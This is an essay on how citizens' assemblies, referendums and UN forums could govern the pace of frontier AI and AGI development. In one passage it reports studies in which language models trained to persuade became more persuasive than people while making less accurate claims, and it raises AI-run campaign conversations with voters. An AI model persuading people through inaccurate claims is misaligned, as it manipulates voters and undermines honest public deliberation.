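Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments. They treat the situation as a stag hunt, in which each lab and each country would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. They therefore see no need for a world regulator with the power to coerce. The labs and countries need assurance, which requires verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". Inspectors would check whether the labs were keeping to the agreed pace, and the assembly would give the world a reason to believe the inspectors' findings.

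If seats in a global assembly were allotted by population, about 180 of 1,000 members would be Indian, 170 Chinese, 190 African and 42 American. Choosing them would be less difficult than it seems. A global assembly on climate in 2021 drew 100 points at random on a map, weighted by population. Local organisations then recruited several people near each point, and a second lottery chose one of them. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe plans for a permanent version, which would also start with climate.

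Independence is much harder. Nobody could recruit 170 people in China and give them months of uncensored evidence without the government's permission. A member who had to go home afterwards might not feel free to say that a Chinese lab was cheating, and American officials would discount that member's testimony for the same reason. An assembly without Chinese members would avoid this problem but could hardly act as a witness to China.

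The assembly would also depend on what inspectors could see. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that the technical and governance tools for pacing the whole field don't yet exist. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a hostile reply to that statement, says no inspector could check companies inside an authoritarian state as large as China. If that is right, even an honest assembly of a thousand citizens would have nothing to report. If inspection is possible, somebody still has to decide what counts as too fast. A randomly chosen body has one advantage over labs and ministries in making that decision, since its members have no product or election to protect.

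A month earlier, Landemore had proposed a faster scheme in three stages. First, within months, the labs' chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and must never do, and draft a minimal global constitution from the answers. Then people would discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would inform a global assembly convened by the United Nations, which could ratify or replace the draft. The result would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke but no court enforces.

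The September assembly has to be independent of the labs, while the August consultation would run on their products. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach about a billion people a month, which no public body can match. But the companies would be using systems they had trained to ask the public how far the companies should restrict themselves. Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, and compares it to early constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. The comparison assumes there will be time to correct the draft. If the companies build AGI before the third stage, only the stage they ran will have influenced the decision.

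### A council that chooses constitutions

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, would give citizens real control over a narrower matter, the standards for AI models that the federal government buys. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Labs, research groups and anyone who collected 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. The federal government would then buy only models that followed one of the three.

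Labs would have no legal duty to comply, but few would want to lose federal contracts, and Frazier expects other large customers to prefer the same standard. So the council's choice would have consequences that the consultations by Anthropic and OpenAI never had. For this one decision, the council would rank well above them on the democracy scale.

But the council's members couldn't reject all the options. The proposal leaves the labs free to build AGI, as long as the version they sell to the government behaves in approved ways. A company could also train one model for the government and another for everyone else. Experts in government and industry would compile the materials from which members learn about AI, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would vet them. The same centre would assess the candidates, also with industry involvement, and could call the council back to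 consider amendments.

### Getting a hearing at the United Nations

International meetings on AI are still mostly for governments and companies. When the UN Security Council discussed AI's dangers in September 2026, the only outside speakers were heads of AI companies and Yoshua Bengio. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* points out that, apart from member states' representatives, the council heard from no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society.

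The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, wants to give the public a say in these meetings. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute and groups from India, Uganda and Morocco. Communities would hold assemblies on AI and send their conclusions to global forums. People chosen from across the world would also deliberate together. The track's report, which the Social Science Research Council summarises, argues that this would help governments too, because local people who took part would become allies for reform.

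The natural place for it is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting that the General Assembly set up in 2025. Campaigners launched their report in Geneva around the first Dialogue in July 2026, then sent recommendations for the next one to the UN. In September they were still holding workshops, in San Francisco, Washington and online, to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The track has an organisation and a plan, but no UN mandate. Geneva will host another global AI summit in June 2027.

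### Experts, mandates and delay

Whoever chooses the witnesses can steer an assembly without rigging anything. If opinions can move by forty points in a weekend, the people who write the briefing also have a great deal of power. In *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, one organiser expects that AI safety would not come up as a concern in most countries' assemblies by default, and openly proposes educating the public about it beforehand. Someone at an AI lab could object that this is an attempt to influence the vote in advance, and would be tempted to fund public education too.

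Courts deal with the same problem by letting each side call witnesses and question the other's. An assembly on AGI could hear from an engineer from a lab, a critic who wants a ban, an economist, and someone waiting for a cure, each named by their own side. Members should also be able to ask for witnesses nobody offered, as the Cambridge board could. This would make bias visible, though it would not remove it.

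A weak mandate is the more common failure. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit the proposals of France's climate convention to parliament, a referendum or regulators "without filter". Its 150 members worked for about nine months and produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, and the government weakened or dropped many of the others. Internazionale reports that most of the organisers it interviewed don't mind non-binding proposals, because they want to give people a stronger voice while leaving elected politicians in charge. That seems reasonable for waste collection in Brussels, but for AGI it would repeat the British experience with GM crops.

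Of the procedures here, Ireland's pairing of a citizens' assembly with a referendum comes closest to giving the public both knowledge and control. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and 64% of the members who voted thought abortion should be available for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. Parliament put the ban to a referendum the next year, and 66% voted to remove it. A small group did the detailed work before the whole electorate decided, but this arrangement requires a government to agree in advance to hold the vote.

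The French and Irish processes each took many months, and a lab can release several models in that time. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, another post on the same forum, suggests that an assembly decide slowly and in advance how much risk society will bear, and that officials apply those limits when a model exceeds them, because an assembly is poorly suited to diagnosing an urgent technical incident. DemocracyNext considers slowness a merit because it may leave time for a safer and more legitimate decision, but that holds only if the labs wait.

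An assembly can't make AI labs wait, and neither can the government of a country with no frontier labs, but such a country can restrict what the labs sell there. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits. The conditions could include limits set by an assembly. This would give the public in those countries some power over what a lab sells, but less over what it trains, because a company that expects to replace half of the world's office workers may be willing to give up sales in Brazil for a year.

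### When AI systems take part

AI can let many more people take part in public deliberation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that software that summarises what people say could extend small-group discussion to far more people than the tens or hundreds who fit in a traditional assembly. Google DeepMind has tested a system that uses the opinions of a small group to draft a statement they might all accept. In experiments published in *Science* in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

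But summarizing people's views involves choices. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey and found that some were more secular or more individualist than any society in it. If such a model merged the views of a billion people, it might make devout villagers sound like Californians. Taiwan's rule that AI may only facilitate reduces this danger, as did its use of a model that Taiwanese people had helped to tune. Palfrey (2026), in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, would not let AI choose which questions are worth asking, because he thinks AI cannot do this and democracy requires people to do it.

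AI systems can also argue for one side. In a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it considerably more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make its claims less accurate. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters.

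In a referendum, a campaign could use such a system to hold a separate conversation with every voter. If the vote was as close as Austria's, the campaign wouldn't need to persuade many of them. Both sides could use AI, but in a vote on AGI only one side would include the companies with the best models. Election law could require campaigns to disclose automated conversations and keep records of them, but that rule wouldn't apply when a voter asks her usual chatbot how to vote.

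Assembly members are easier to protect, because they hear both sides in the same room and can ask one another what they thought. But they would still have their phones at home in the evenings, and a member who asked Claude whether society should slow Anthropic down would be consulting an interested party, even if the answer was fair.

### Can one country accept a risk for everyone?

Even a perfect national procedure would leave out most of the people affected. The winner of the 2024 US presidential election received about 77 million votes, equal to less than 1% of the world's population. If Americans voted for AGI after a year of assemblies and an honest campaign, their government would have a good reason to let the labs continue, and American opponents would have a reason to accept the decision. A farmer in Bangladesh would have no such reason, because she would face the same risk of dying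 in a catastrophe without having had a vote.

Defenders of national decisions can say that countries impose risks on one another all the time, by burning coal or running reactors near a border. Under international law, states are supposed to prevent serious harm to their neighbours, but this rule is hard to enforce. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France's nuclear tests above the Pacific. The court told France to avoid spreading fallout on their territory while it considered the case. France, a democracy, kept testing until it announced in 1974 that it would stop, and the court never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful.

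One electorate can reject AGI on its own authority, at least for the labs in its territory, but a decision to build it needs wider agreement. A country that refuses to build AGI may deprive foreigners of cures, but it doesn't expose them to a danger they never agreed to, and they remain free to look for the cures themselves. A treaty could let development continue once governments that represent most of humanity had agreed. Assemblies in those countries would meet first, and a global assembly would hear objections from people whose governments never asked them. The agreement that Washington and Beijing may eventually reach would be easier to negotiate and would cover nearly all of the frontier labs. But the two governments represent only about a fifth of humanity, and most of those people can't vote their government out.
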